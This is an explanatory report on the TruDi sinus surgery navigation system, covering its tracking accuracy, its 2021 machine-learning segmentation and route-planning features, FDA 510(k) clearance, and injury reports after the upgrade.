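# Injury and malfunction reports on Acclarent's TruDi Navigation System after its 2021 machine-learning upgrade

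## What is TruDi, and how does it show a surgeon where an instrument is?

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons the live position of an instrument on a scan of the patient taken before the operation, a technique called surgical navigation or image-guided surgery. Acclarent, then a Johnson & Johnson company, launched it in the United States in 2018 for sinus surgery and added machine-learning software in autumn 2021. In February 2026 Reuters reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries involving TruDi before that upgrade and at least 100 after it. Such reports do not establish what caused an injury. Some possible causes, such as the anatomy of the sinuses and the tracking method TruDi has used from the start, have nothing to do with machine learning.

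### The sinuses and what lies next to them

The sinuses are four pairs of air-filled cavities in the bones around the nose. The maxillary sinuses lie in the cheeks, the frontal sinuses lie in the forehead, and the ethmoid sinuses, which are made up of small cells, lie between the eyes. The sphenoid sinuses are the deepest, at the centre of the skull. *Endoscopic Sphenoid Sinus Anatomic Considerations*, a study of 60 cadavers, found that the front wall of the sphenoid sinus was an average of 73 mm from the bony point at the base of the nose. Each sinus drains through a narrow opening, and the sphenoid's averaged about 3 mm across in those cadavers.

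Little bone separates these cavities from the organs around them. The wall between the ethmoid sinus and the eye socket is called the lamina papyracea. In *Evaluation of lamina papyracea dehiscence with paranasal computed tomography*, Deniz and Tekinhatun (2024) examined it for natural gaps, which surgeons need to know about before they operate. *Tomographic assessment of anatomical boundaries in endoscopic frontal sinusotomy* measured how much room a surgeon has on the approach. In scans of 148 patients, the lamina was on average 8.4 mm from the middle turbinate, a ridge of bone inside the nose that serves as a landmark, and 4 mm from it in the tightest case.

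The ethmoid sinuses lie below the skull base, the thin bone between the sinuses and the brain. Anatomists disagree about its weakest point. *CBCT Assessment of Ethmoid Roof Variations* gives the usual answer, a small upright plate called the lateral lamella. *X-ray based 3D histology provides new anatomical and clinical insights* (2026) found the thinnest bone in the floor of the groove beside that plate, though in only two specimens. An instrument that breaks through either place can injure the brain or let the fluid around it leak into the nose.

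The sphenoid sinus is next to the structures that are most dangerous to damage. The internal carotid artery, which supplies much of the brain, and the optic nerve both run along its side wall. Damage there can cause catastrophic bleeding from the artery and loss of sight, ranging from a temporary gap in the visual field to permanent blindness, according to *Morphological and Epidemiological Analysis of the Sphenoid Sinus Based on Computed Tomography* (Bechev, Markov and colleagues, 2026).

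The bone between the sphenoid sinus and the carotid artery is often thin. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Sphenoid Sinus Pneumatization and Its Relation to Bulging of Surrounding Neurovascular Structures*, opened 100 half-heads from cadavers and took measurements with calipers. One stretch of the carotid bulged into the sinus in 65 of them. Where the sinus was most fully filled with air, the bone over the artery averaged 0.3 mm. The bone over the optic nerve was even thinner, at 0.2 mm, and the nerve lay on average only 1.9 mm behind the sinus's front wall, which a surgeon opens to get in. The bone measures somewhat thicker in living patients. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Relationships of sphenoid sinus pneumatization with internal carotid artery characteristics*, graded the thinnest bone over the carotid on computed tomography (CT) scans, and their counts add up to 314 of 635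 sides with 1 mm or less.

In some people the artery has no bony cover at all, but estimates of how many vary widely. The study of 60 cadavers found a bare carotid in 20% of sinuses, while Cho and colleagues found one among their 65 bulging arteries. Among studies of CT scans, *Risky anatomical variations of sphenoid sinus and surrounding structures* gives 0.4% and *Surgical-related Morphological Characteristics of Sphenoid Sinuses* gives 37 to 38%. Cho and colleagues attribute the high figures to CT, which rarely shows very thin bone, so a reader mistakes it for a gap. That is plausible for the CT studies but cannot explain the 20% in dissected heads. This limit of CT matters more for navigation than the true percentage does, because a navigation system relies on the scan, and bone 0.3 mm thick is thinner than a single slice of many sinus scans.

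### Sinus surgery, balloons and the need for navigation

Most sinus operations treat chronic inflammation that medicines have failed to control. *Comprehensive review on endonasal endoscopic sinus surgery* (Weber and Hosemann, 2015) lists the aims as restoring ventilation and drainage, removing polyps and other diseased tissue, and sparing healthy lining and the anatomical landmarks. The surgeon works through the nostrils with an endoscope, a thin tube that carries light and a camera, and with instruments that cut, scrape or apply suction.

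Balloon sinuplasty is a gentler alternative for some patients. The surgeon threads a thin guide into a blocked sinus opening, slides a small balloon along it, and inflates the balloon to widen the opening. Acclarent pioneered the technique, and TruDi was partly intended to add navigation to it. According to MPO (2018), a trade magazine for device makers, the system launched alongside a balloon device that Acclarent described as the first with three-dimensional navigation.

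An endoscope shows the surface in front of its lens but not what lies behind bone, and a guide that has entered a sinus soon passes out of view. Blood, polyps and scars from earlier operations also hide the landmarks that surgeons steer by. A CT scan shows the bone and the cavities behind it, but not where the instrument is. TruDi adds the instrument's position as a marker on the scan, which the surgeon views on a screen. The surgeon still decides where to move the instrument, because TruDi does not hold or move it and does not stop the surgeon from going too far.

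There is fairly good evidence that navigation helps. Allen, Talmadge and Citardi (2024), in *Semi-Quantitative Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery*, cite earlier research in which it reduced both minor and major complications, but they also mention surgeons' frustration with apparent inaccuracies. UTHealth (2017), the medical school where Citardi works, acknowledged in an announcement that navigation in general has "periods of suboptimal performance during the most critical parts of procedures".

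### From scan to screen

The process begins with the CT scan, a stack of X-ray slices that a computer can combine into a three-dimensional image. Staff load the scan onto TruDi's workstation from a disc, a USB drive or the hospital network. At this stage, the image has not yet been matched to the position of the patient on the table.

Registration matches the coordinates of the scan to those of the patient's head. The surgeon runs a tracked probe over the face while the system records the probe's positions. Allen and colleagues counted an average of 276 points per registration. Software then searches for the alignment that brings these points closest to the skin surface in the scan. It usually does this by searching for the rotation R and shift t that minimize the sum of |R·p_i + t − s_i|², where p_i is a point recorded by the probe and s_i is the nearest point on the scanned skin.

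The whole map depends on R and t, and a good fit on the face does not guarantee a good fit deeper in. If the rotation is wrong by one degree about the base of the nose, points on the face near that pivot are still mapped almost correctly, but the front wall of the sphenoid sinus, 73 mm further back, is misplaced by about 1.3 mm.

The next step is electromagnetic tracking, which locates a small sensor in the instrument's tip. The manufacturer explains the method in its summary for the FDA's clearance of version 2, which the consultancy Innolitics republishes on its page *TruDi Navigation System*. An emitter pad generates a weak magnetic field whose strength and direction vary from place to place in a known way. The field induces a current in the sensor that depends on where the sensor is and which way it points. The workstation calculates the sensor's position from that current. Magnetic fields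 pass through tissue and bone, so the system can track the tip inside the head without a line of sight to it.

Patients' heads move during surgery, if only because surgeons push on them. The surgeon therefore fixes TruDi's patient tracker to the forehead, so that it moves with the skull. The system follows both the tracker and the instrument, so it can distinguish movement of the instrument's tip inside the head from movement of the head itself. None of this is unusual. *Photon-Counting Computed Tomography Enables Image-Guided Navigation of the Paranasal Sinuses* (2026) tested four competing systems, and all four used a reference marker on the forehead and registration by points, or by points and surfaces together.

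Finally, TruDi shows the instrument tip as an icon on slices of the scan in three directions, and updates its location ten times a second. A tip moving at 10 mm a second therefore travels 1 mm between updates. Allen and colleagues note that the system tracks the centre of the tip, which matters near an artery. The standard probe is 1.4 mm wide, but TruDi's suction tube is 3.4 mm wide, so its edge can be 1.7 mm closer to the artery than the tracked point is.

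The machine-learning features added in 2021 label anatomy on the scan and calculate routes through it. They use the scan and the instrument's tracked position, so any error in registration or tracking also affects a surgeon who relies on them.

### How accurate the position is

TruDi version 2, which the FDA cleared in January 2020, has a specified error of 2 mm RMS. RMS (root mean square) error is the square root of the average squared error. It describes the typical size of the errors but doesn't limit any single error. For example, if nine readings are off by 1 mm and a tenth is off by 5.5 mm, the RMS error is just under 2 mm.

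The other two figures are test results. In the bench test, engineers compared TruDi's readings with those of a highly accurate robot throughout the space the system covers, and the mean error was 0.55 mm. In the simulated-use test, they followed the complete routine, including CT registration, and the mean error was 1.1 mm. According to the summary, the displayed angle of instruments was accurate to within 6 degrees. Tests on cadavers assessed clinical accuracy only qualitatively, and the company submitted no measurements from patients.

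The summary for version 2 sets these results beside those for the first version, and Innolitics also carries the summary for version 3.

| Version | FDA clearance | Mean error on the bench (standard deviation) | Mean error in simulated use (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 2018 | 0.55 mm (0.7) | 0.63 mm (0.2) |
| 2 | January 2020 | 0.55 mm (0.7) | 1.1 mm (0.2) |
| 3 | July 2023 | 0.55 mm (0.2) | 1.2 mm (0.2) |

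The error in simulated use nearly doubled between the first version and the second, before the machine-learning upgrade. The summary gives no reason for the increase and states only that the difference raises no new concerns. In bench tests of version 2, the standard deviation was larger than the mean error. Since an error cannot be less than zero, this implies many small errors and a few much larger ones.

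Allen and colleagues have the best figures from real operations. They studied version 2.3 in 20 patients between August and December 2022. The surgeon rested the instrument tip against bone and saved a snapshot. The researchers later replayed the system's log, placed a sphere at the tip's recorded position, and enlarged it until it touched the nearest bone on the scan. With perfect navigation, the recorded position would already be on the bone, so the sphere's radius gave the error. Across 98 checks, the mean error was 0.93 mm, 80% of errors were 1 mm or less, and the largest was 3 mm.

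That is a good result, close to the simulated-use figure, and it came from the year after the upgrade. However, the method can miss an error that runs parallel to the wall, because the recorded tip stays as close to bone, and the researchers preferred spots where the tip touched two or three structures at once for better measurements. Biosense Webster, the manufacturer, supplied the log data, and Citardi has been a paid consultant to Acclarent. Twenty patients at one institution are too few to say much about the rare large errors that would injure somebody. The study tested registration and tracking and did not evaluate the machine-learning features.

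Other results are more mixed. *Navigation accuracy after automatic- and hybrid-surface registration* cites published clinical accuracies of 0.5 to 2.77 mm and says skull base surgery needs accuracy better than 1 mm. Allen and colleagues note that published errors are often near 2 mm, and that many surgeons describe errors above 3 mm.

### Why the error can grow in a patient

Registration has the largest influence on accuracy, and it depends on skill. Allen and colleagues measured a mean error of 0.81 mm when attending (senior) surgeons registered TruDi. When trainees did it, the mean error was 1.5 mm overall and 1.8 mm in the sphenoid sinus. The trainees had collected slightly more points, so a shortage of points doesn't explain their larger error. The researchers point to technique, because pressing the probe too hard dents the skin, which then no longer matches the scan.

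If the forehead tracker slips after registration, every later position shifts, but the picture on the screen looks as convincing as before. *Electromagnetic surgical navigation in patients undergoing mandibular surgery* describes a related problem in jaw surgery. One of eleven patients had a registration error of 4.1 mm because a sensor was loose in its housing, so that fault was visible in the registration figure. Another patient had a registration error of only 0.7 mm, but the navigation missed anatomical landmarks by 4.9 mm on average, compared with a mean of 3.2 mm over all eleven patients. These numbers do not transfer to TruDi, because the lower jaw moves against the skull and is a harder target than a sinus. But a low registration error could accompany a wrong position in any such system.

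Electromagnetic tracking is especially vulnerable to metal. Iron and steel near the patient distort the magnetic field, so the system calculates the instrument's position using incorrect assumptions about the field. *Novel microscope-based visual display and nasopharyngeal registration for auditory brainstem implantation* warns that such distortion "could drastically degrade the accuracy", although careful placement of the emitter can keep errors well under a millimetre.

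Bending an instrument affects TruDi's tracking less than that of some rival systems, because TruDi's sensors sit in the instrument's tip. A system that tracks the handle has to infer where the tip is, and misplaces it when the shaft flexes. According to the device summary on Innolitics, Acclarent supplies a bending tool with its TruDi Curette, a scraping instrument, so that surgeons can shape the shaft.

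The scan also goes out of date. It shows the head as it was on the day of the scan, and swelling may have changed since then. During the operation, the display continues to show bone and tissue that the surgeon has removed, so even a correctly placed icon may appear on a wall that is no longer there.

### What a few millimetres mean beside the carotid

Suppose a surgeon is clearing the sphenoid sinus with the 3.4 mm suction tube, and the screen shows the centre of the tip 3 mm from the bone over the carotid artery. The tube's edge is 1.7 mm from its centre, so the apparent gap between the tube and the bone is 1.3 mm.

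If the tube is closer to the artery than its icon suggests, an error of 1.1 mm, the average for version 2 in simulated use, leaves a real gap of 0.2 mm. An error of 2 mm, equal to the specification, leaves no gap. For the screen to look the same, the edge of the tube would have to be 0.7 mm past the surface of the bone, which is about 0.3 mm thick. An error of the same size in the opposite direction would do no harm, because it would make the artery look nearer than it is.

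So a system that meets its specification can still fail to show which side of that bone the instrument is on. Navigation is accurate enough to show which sinus the tip has entered, or that the artery is nearby. For the final millimetre, surgeons rely on the endoscope, touch and their knowledge of the anatomy. They check the system by placing the tip on a landmark they can see and comparing its position with the icon's, and Allen and colleagues advise them to repeat this throughout an operation. Acclarent's safety notice, which Hearing Review printed with the launch announcement, lists unintended injury to the eye sockets or the central nervous system among the risks of inaccurate navigation.

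An injury during a TruDi operation could therefore have several causes, including poor registration, a disturbed magnetic field, a software fault, or a surgeon's mistake while the icon was in the right place.

### Who made and sold it

Acclarent developed TruDi with Biosense Webster, another Johnson & Johnson company, by adapting Biosense's technology for electromagnetically tracking catheters in the heart to work in the nose. The summary in Innolitics' *Acclarent ENT Navigation System (K173628)* lists Biosense's CARTO ENT system as the earlier device on which the first version built. The FDA cleared that version on 10 March 2018. Surgeons in Houston had already used an Acclarent navigation platform, as UTHealth announced in November 2017. The first cases of the commercial launch took place on 16 April 2018 at two US facilities, and MPO reported the launch on 1 May.

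The version 2 summary in Innolitics lists Biosense Webster (Israel) as the physical manufacturer and Acclarent as the distributor, a division of roles later used as a defence in court. In 2024 Johnson & Johnson sold Acclarent to Integra LifeSciences, a US medical device company, and the regulatory listing *K231862 TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)* now describes Acclarent as an Integra subsidiary. The 2021 upgrade and the 2023 recall both came before the sale.

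## What did the 2021 machine-learning upgrade add?

The 2021 upgrade added two features to TruDi's software. TruSeg automatically labels structures on the patient's CT scan and warns the surgeon when an instrument gets close to one. TruPath draws the shortest route between two points the surgeon chooses.

Acclarent (2021) announced TruSeg and TruPath in a press release on 30 September 2021, and its president, Jeff Hopkins, called the launch "a leap forward". The company wrote that the package uses "a machine learning algorithm", which is software that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It said that TruSeg labels structures including the eyes and the brain, and promised that TruPath's route "doesn't cross bone".

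The release gives no accuracy figures for either feature. The only source it cites for TruDi's "consistent accuracy" is a user guide dated November 2018, almost three years before the upgrade. Charles Ebert, the surgeon who praised the technology in the release, was a paid consultant to Acclarent.

The warnings also work with powered instruments. Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, reported the first operations with the TruDi Shaver Blade, which cuts away tissue in the sinuses. The system alerts the surgeon when the blade approaches structures such as the brain or eyes.

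### How software learns to label a scan

A CT scan consists of voxels, small boxes that each hold one density value. Segmentation assigns each voxel to a structure, such as the brain, or to none. Many soft tissues have nearly the same density, so the software has to use shape and position as well as density.

Acclarent has not described TruSeg's model, but academic work shows how such a model is usually built. For *A Label-Efficient Framework for Automated Sinonasal CT Segmentation in Image-Guided Surgery* (2024), Sahu, Xiao and colleagues started with 40 scans. A surgical resident and a trainee outlined four structures by hand on 16 of them, and a senior surgeon checked the outlines. Even an experienced labeller needed 15 to 20 hours to mark three structures in ten scans.

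During training, a neural network takes in a scan and estimates the probability that each voxel belongs to each structure. The training program compares these estimates with the hand-drawn labels and calculates a loss, a number that grows with the disagreement between them. It adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats the process until the loss stops falling. Researchers hold back some labelled scans for testing, because a network can do well on the scans it was trained on and badly on new ones.

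Sahu and colleagues trained a second network to bend one scan until it fits another, so that one patient's labels could help label another's scan. This let them use the 24 unlabelled scans too. The finished model labelled a new scan in under five seconds.

### How researchers score the labels

The most common score is the Dice coefficient, which measures how far two sets of voxels overlap:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

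Here A is the set of voxels the expert marked, B is the set the model marked, and A ∩ B is the set both marked. Suppose the expert marks 100 voxels as optic nerve and the model marks 90, with 76 in common. The Dice score is 2 × 76 / 190 = 0.8. Scores range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

The same error lowers the Dice score more for a small structure than for a large one. If the model marks a plate of tissue four voxels thick one voxel too far to the side, three of the four layers still overlap and the score is 0.75. The same shift in a plate 40 voxels thick gives 0.975. At the voxel size Sahu and colleagues used, the error is 0.46 mm in both cases.

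A model can score high on a large structure and still leave a dangerous gap. If it labels a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres perfectly except for one missed cubic centimetre just above the skull base, it scores 0.9996, but the software has no label where a sinus instrument is most likely to enter the brain.

Researchers therefore also measure surface distance. For each point on either outline, they find the nearest point on the other outline, and then they average all these distances. With eight hand-labelled scans in training, the model that Sahu and colleagues built had these average results:

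| Structure | Dice | Surface distance |
|---|---|---|
| Maxillary sinus | 0.95 | 0.45 mm |
| Inferior turbinate (a ridge inside the nose) | 0.88 | 0.57 mm |
| Nasal septum | 0.83 | 0.72 mm |
| Optic nerve | 0.60 | 1.12 mm |

The model was least accurate at labelling the optic nerve, the smallest of the four structures and the only one whose injury can blind a patient. Accuracy on the optic nerve also depended most on the amount of training data. With only one labelled scan for training, its Dice score was 0.21 and its surface distance was 4.73 mm.

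These results come from easy cases, because the researchers left out patients with polyps, tumours or earlier injuries, although polyps are a common reason for sinus surgery. Even so, the model often mistakenly labelled small patches outside the real structure, and the researchers added a step to delete them.

### How software finds the shortest path

Finding a route does not require machine learning. Biosense Webster applied for a patent on a conventional method in December 2019. The application, *Three Dimensional Mapping System For Cranial Surgical Pathways And Method* (Palti, Bettan and colleagues, 2021), adapts a standard search procedure called A* ("A-star").

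The software first uses CT density to separate open space from barriers. Density is measured in Hounsfield units, where air is about −1,000 and water is 0. The inventors' example threshold is −500, so air counts as open while tissue and bone count as barriers. The surgeon then picks an entry point and a target.

For each voxel it considers, the software calculates F = G + H. G is the distance travelled from the entry point, and H is the straight-line distance left to the target. The search then repeats these steps:

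1. Take the candidate voxel with the lowest F.
2. Look at the 26 voxels around it, and ignore barriers and voxels that the search has already finished with.
3. Calculate F for the others, add them to the candidates, and record which voxel the route came from.
4. If this gives a shorter route to an existing candidate, replace the old record.

When the search reaches the target, the software follows the records back to the entry point, and the voxels along the way form the path. If the search runs out of candidates first, there is no open route.

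A shortest path tends to run along walls, in the same way that a person in a hurry cuts corners. To prevent this, Palti and colleagues add a penalty to G:

P = max(0, p − d)

Here d is the distance to the nearest dense voxel and p is the clearance they want, 0.8 mm in their example. A candidate with 10.0 mm travelled and 20.0 mm to go that lies 0.3 mm from a wall has a penalty of 0.5 mm, so F is 30.5 mm. Another has 10.2 mm travelled and 20.1 mm to go but lies 1 mm from the wall, so it has no penalty and F is 30.3 mm. The search tries the second candidate first, although its route is longer.

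The inventors also speed up the search by skipping neighbours that the previous voxel shares, which cuts the average number checked from 26 to 14.8. A companion patent, *Three dimensional mapping system for cranial surgical pathways with semi-targets and method* (Palti, Bettan and colleagues, 2022), describes a system that lets the surgeon add an intermediate point, for instance where the route must pass through a narrow gap.

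### Which feature uses machine learning?

The 2021 upgrade almost certainly added TruSeg, and perhaps only TruSeg. Acclarent's release describes the package as a whole as using machine learning. A company post on LinkedIn seems to go further. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the post describes machine learning as both identifying anatomy and calculating "the shortest, valid path between two points specified by the physician".

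The patents suggest that TruPath does not use machine learning. Palti and colleagues describe only densities, distances and a search, and automatic route-finding for sinus surgery is older than the upgrade. The European Patent Office's *Automatic ENT Surgery Preplanning Using a Backtracking Maze Problem Solution* (2017), first filed in August 2015, describes a method for finding a route through the open voxels of a CT scan. *Efficient Automatic Finding of Minimal Ear-Nose-Throat (ENT) Path for Probe*, by Pinsky, Gliner and Palti, describes a search that starts at the target and works backwards.

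However, the product may differ from the patent, and TruPath could use TruSeg's labels as extra obstacles. *Here Are Some New Advances in Sinus Navigation Systems* (Kean, 2022), an article in a trade magazine for ear, nose and throat surgeons, quotes the surgeon Waleed Abuzeid on planning software that picks a path around marked structures. If TruPath works that way, a wrong label could also produce a wrong path. Most likely, machine learning labels the scan and a conventional search draws the route, but Acclarent has not confirmed this.

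### Does TruSeg label the carotid artery?

No public description of TruSeg mentions the carotid. Acclarent's release and the later report on the shaver blade name only the eyes and the brain, but both use "such as" before them, so the full list could be longer.

In Kean's article, published about six months after the launch, Ebert said that newer systems can automatically segment the contents of the eye socket, the brain and soft tissues. For arteries, he described surgeons placing warning points themselves, for example on the anterior ethmoid artery, a small vessel near the skull base. He was talking about newer systems in general, but he was also one of TruDi's first users.

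In *A Deep Learning Framework for Analysis of the Eustachian Tube*, Amanian, Jain and colleagues (2024) released code for a model that labels the carotid artery. The carotid is harder to label than the eyes because, on a CT scan without injected dye, blood has about the same density as the tissue around it.

TruSeg therefore probably did not label the carotid automatically when it launched, though the evidence is limited. This matters because the two patients who sued in Texas both allege a carotid injury. Without a carotid label or a warning point, TruDi would give no warning near the artery even when it was working as designed.

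### What Acclarent has not published

Acclarent has not published how many scans it used to train the algorithm, which hospitals and scanners they came from, or whether they included patients with polyps or earlier sinus operations. It also has not published Dice scores or surface distances for any structure, how close an instrument must come to trigger a warning, or how often warnings are missing or false. One of the Texas lawsuits alleges that the company accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology, but nobody outside the case can tell what that percentage would measure.

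The FDA summary for version 3, which Innolitics republishes, lists "Segmentation manual editing" and a three-dimensional view of the path among the additions since version 2. The editing feature suggests that by 2023 the manufacturer expected surgeons would sometimes want to correct a label. The summary covers tests of accuracy, software functions and electrical safety, but it reports no score for segmentation.

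### How the upgrade could mislead a surgeon

A label can be too small, too large or in the wrong place. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Model Automatically Segments MRI Images* describes a model for magnetic resonance scans that missed part of an artery and labeled an area beyond the colon's edge as colon. For TruSeg, a label that is too small is more dangerous than one that is too large, because it makes the brain or eye look further from the instrument than it is. Even an accurate label would trigger a late warning if it covered only the eyeball, because an instrument that breaks into the eye socket meets fat and muscle first.

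A warning can be late or missing because it depends on both the label and the tracked position, and their errors can add up. Suppose the system is set to warn at 3 mm. If the label stops 1 mm short of the brain's real surface, and the icon is 1.1 mm further from the brain than the tip really is, the centre of the tip is only 0.9 mm from the brain when the warning comes. The edge of TruDi's standard probe is 0.7 mm from its centre, which leaves 0.2 mm between the probe and the brain. Sahu and colleagues similarly write that tracking errors above 1 mm limit the use of labels in surgery.

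A larger warning distance would leave more room for error, but it could also trigger too many warnings because sinus surgeons have to work close to the eye socket. In the tightest anatomy described earlier, 4 mm separated the middle turbinate from the wall of the socket. A system that warned 3 mm from that wall would sound across three-quarters of the gap, and a surgeon who hears constant warnings during normal work may start to ignore them.

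The search that Palti and colleagues describe could produce a path too close to an artery, because it treats every wall alike, whether the carotid or another air cell lies behind it. Its penalty for being near a wall also ends 0.8 mm away, while TruDi's suction tube has a radius of 1.7 mm. A surgeon could not keep the tube centred on a path 0.8 mm from the wall without touching the wall. TruPath's actual clearance could be larger. Acclarent promises only that the path does not cross bone, whereas the patent application also excludes soft tissue. If TruPath checked only for bone, it could in principle draw a path through an artery with no bony cover, but there is no evidence that it does.

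Labels and a highlighted route may encourage overreliance because they make the display look more authoritative without making the icon more accurate. Martin Citardi, who led the real-world accuracy study of TruDi, says in UTHealth Houston's *Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2024) that surgeons already tend to trust themselves too much: "[W]e're not as accurate as we think we are." He adds that the person who registers the patient is often the least experienced in the room. However, TruDi did better in that study than the surgeons had expected. Nobody has published a test of whether TruSeg or TruPath changes how close surgeons go to dangerous structures.

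The new features run on the same system that calculates and displays the instrument's position, so installing them could have introduced a fault in those existing functions. For example, if heavy computation delayed the display by half a second, the icon would lag 5 mm behind an instrument tip moving at 10 mm a second. The upgrade would have caused that error even if every label was correct. There is no public evidence that this happened, but outsiders cannot rule it out without the software's test records and fault logs.

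### Why a wrong label should not move the icon

Most of these faults would leave the icon in the right place. According to the manufacturer's description in Innolitics, neither tracking nor registration relies on TruSeg's labels, so the icon would not move if TruSeg labelled the brain as an eye.

The Biosense Webster patent *ENT image registration* (Zoabi, Pinsky and colleagues, 2024) complicates this because it describes a registration method that begins by finding the patient's eyes in the CT scan. The software uses the line between the eyes to choose bony areas of the head, the surgeon measures those areas with the probe, and the software matches the measurements to the scan. An error in finding the eyes could therefore spoil the registration and shift every later position. The company applied for the patent in 2017, four years before the upgrade, and the abstract does not mention machine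 learning. The upgrade would create this danger only if Acclarent had since started using TruSeg to find the eyes, and nothing public suggests that it did.

Position errors can also have causes unrelated to labels. RegDataLab (2025), which republishes recall notices, lists an October 2025 recall of 1,198 TruDi adapters. Certain revisions of the adapter, when used with certain revisions of the patient tracker, could make the system less accurate than specified.

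According to Reuters, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of the reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. If those reports are literally accurate, the failure was in tracking or registration, which TruDi has relied on since 2018. Machine learning could have caused such a failure only indirectly, through shared code or an undisclosed role in registration.

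Reports may not be worded that exactly, though. A surgeon who trusted a label that outlined the brain too small might also write that the system showed the instrument in the wrong place, when only the outline was wrong. Surgeons can separate the two faults with the landmark check they already use. If the icon matches the landmark, the tracking is right at that spot, and any error there is in the label.

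## Did the FDA review the machine-learning features?

No public record shows that the FDA reviewed TruSeg or TruPath before Acclarent began selling them. The agency cleared one version of TruDi 20 months before the 2021 upgrade and the next almost 22 months after it. Manufacturers can make some software changes without asking the FDA first. Acclarent may have treated the upgrade as one of these, but no public document confirms it.

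### What 510(k) clearance means

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most devices in the highest class, such as artificial heart valves, need premarket approval, and their makers usually have to run clinical trials to get it. TruDi is in the middle class, where most devices need only 510(k) clearance. The FDA grants this clearance to a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate.

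To be substantially equivalent, a device must have the same intended use as its predicate. It must also have the same technology, or its maker must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA therefore compares the device with another product and does not set a maximum rate of failure.

Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. Lenz (2025), in *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, counted 1,247 devices on the FDA's list of AI-enabled products, and 1,195 of them (96%) had this clearance. Another 36 came through De Novo classification, a route for new kinds of device with no predicate, and 16 had premarket approval.

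Clearance is a weaker endorsement than approval. In the letters on TruDi that Innolitics republishes, the FDA told the company that a finding of equivalence does not mean the device complies with the law's other requirements. It also cited a rule against presenting clearance as official approval. Clearance also usually gives a company less protection from injury lawsuits, because federal law overrides fewer state claims against cleared devices than against approved ones.

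TruDi falls under a regulation that is older than its technology. The regulation covers stereotaxic instruments, which it defines as rigid frames with a guide for placing probes in the brain or spinal cord. TruDi has no such frame. According to the regulatory listing *K231862*, its product code, PGW, covers aids for locating surgical instruments in ear, nose and throat operations. The regulation contains only the definition and the device class, with no requirements for software.

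### TruDi's three clearances

| Version | Submission | Cleared | Predicate | Tests on cadavers | Data from patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K173628 | 10 March 2018 | CARTO ENT | Yes | None |
| 2 | K192397 | 30 January 2020 | Version 1 and Fiagon | Yes | None |
| 3 | K231862 | 21 July 2023 | Version 2 | None listed | None |

The first clearance covered navigation inside the nose and sinuses. The company wanted version 2 to cover skull base surgery as well, so it needed a predicate with a wider use. It named version 1 as the main predicate and added the Fiagon Navigation System, a German product that the FDA had cleared for procedures including work on the front of the skull base.

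The summary for version 2, also on Innolitics, states that bench testing supported the wider use. TruDi's mean error on the bench was smaller than Fiagon's 0.9 mm, although its errors varied more. This compares the two tracking systems fairly but provides little evidence about operations on the skull base, where the instrument is close to the brain and the surgeon has less room for error. The FDA took 149 days to clear version 2.

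The FDA cleared version 3 in 28 days through a special 510(k), a shorter route for manufacturers that change their own cleared devices. The FDA therefore handled version 3 as a modest revision of a familiar product. Under this route, the manufacturer can submit its test results in summary form, and the FDA aims to decide within 30 days, so 28 days was normal. The listing *K231862* calls the clearance notably fast compared with an average of 89 days for ear, nose and throat devices, but the comparison is misleading because version 3 took the shorter route.

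### What the tests could and could not find

Engineers measured version 2's accuracy and tested its electrical design, software functions, safety and mechanical strength. They also performed a complete balloon sinuplasty on cadavers to check the workflow. For version 3, the summary on Innolitics lists fewer kinds of test and none on cadavers. Leaving out those tests may have been reasonable, since the tracking hardware had barely changed.

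However, most of these tests could not have revealed a fault in TruSeg. The accuracy tests measure tracking and registration, which do not depend on TruSeg's labels, so TruDi could pass them even if TruSeg labelled part of the brain as empty space.

The software tests came closer to checking the machine-learning features. They covered the system's complete functionality, including error handling, ease of use and speed, so by 2023 they presumably included TruSeg. Such tests can show that a label appears on time and that the program doesn't crash, but not that the label is in the right place.

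In all three summaries, the company stated that clinical data was not necessary. This is common, because FDA rules do not require tests on patients for most AI-enabled devices, according to Reuters. Researchers can measure the accuracy of TruSeg's labels on stored scans without operating on anybody, so the lack of clinical data is less serious than the lack of any published test of that kind.

### The gap between the clearances

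Innolitics checks each summary for certain terms and found no mention of machine learning or image processing in the summary for version 2. This is unsurprising, because version 2 did not yet have the new features.

The summary for version 3 lists manual editing of labels and a three-dimensional view of the path as software additions. These imply that TruDi could already label scans and draw paths, but the summary does not list automatic labelling or route-finding as additions since version 2, and it never mentions machine learning.

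The summary explains other changes in more detail. It says that a new archive for patient data falls outside FDA regulation and that testing of a redesigned instrument hub raised no new safety questions. It even lists an optional touchpad. Its comparison table gives both versions the same main feature, showing an instrument's position on a scan, and the same programming languages. That does not rule out machine learning, because a trained network can run inside a program written in C++, one of the languages listed.

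The FDA cleared other TruDi products between the two versions, but the known ones are instruments. Innolitics' *TruDi Probe* records the clearance of a bendable tracked probe in March 2020, and FDA's *TruDi Curette* records the clearance of a scraping tool in August 2020. The FDA cleared the TruDi Shaver Blade in July 2022. The blade's alerts depend on TruDi's software, so the FDA's reviewers may have seen some information about the labels, but they were reviewing a cutting instrument. A submission for the software could exist under another name, but none is known.

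The best clue to whether the FDA reviewed the features is its *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), which identifies the affected software as version 2.3.1 and gives K192397, the January 2020 submission, as its clearance. This suggests that Acclarent was still selling updated software under the older clearance almost two years after the upgrade, as one would expect if the company had decided that the upgrade needed no new submission. But Acclarent has not published which software version introduced TruSeg, and a recall notice does not explain how a company handled each earlier change.

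The FDA may also have examined the machine-learning features in 2023. The full submission for version 3 is not public, and the agency warns that published summaries omit most of what a company may submit. Reviewers could have asked for and received data on how accurate the labels were. Any such review would have come after surgeons had used the features for nearly two years. Both operations in the Texas lawsuits, in June 2022 and May 2023, took place before the FDA cleared version 3.

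### When a software change needs a new 510(k)

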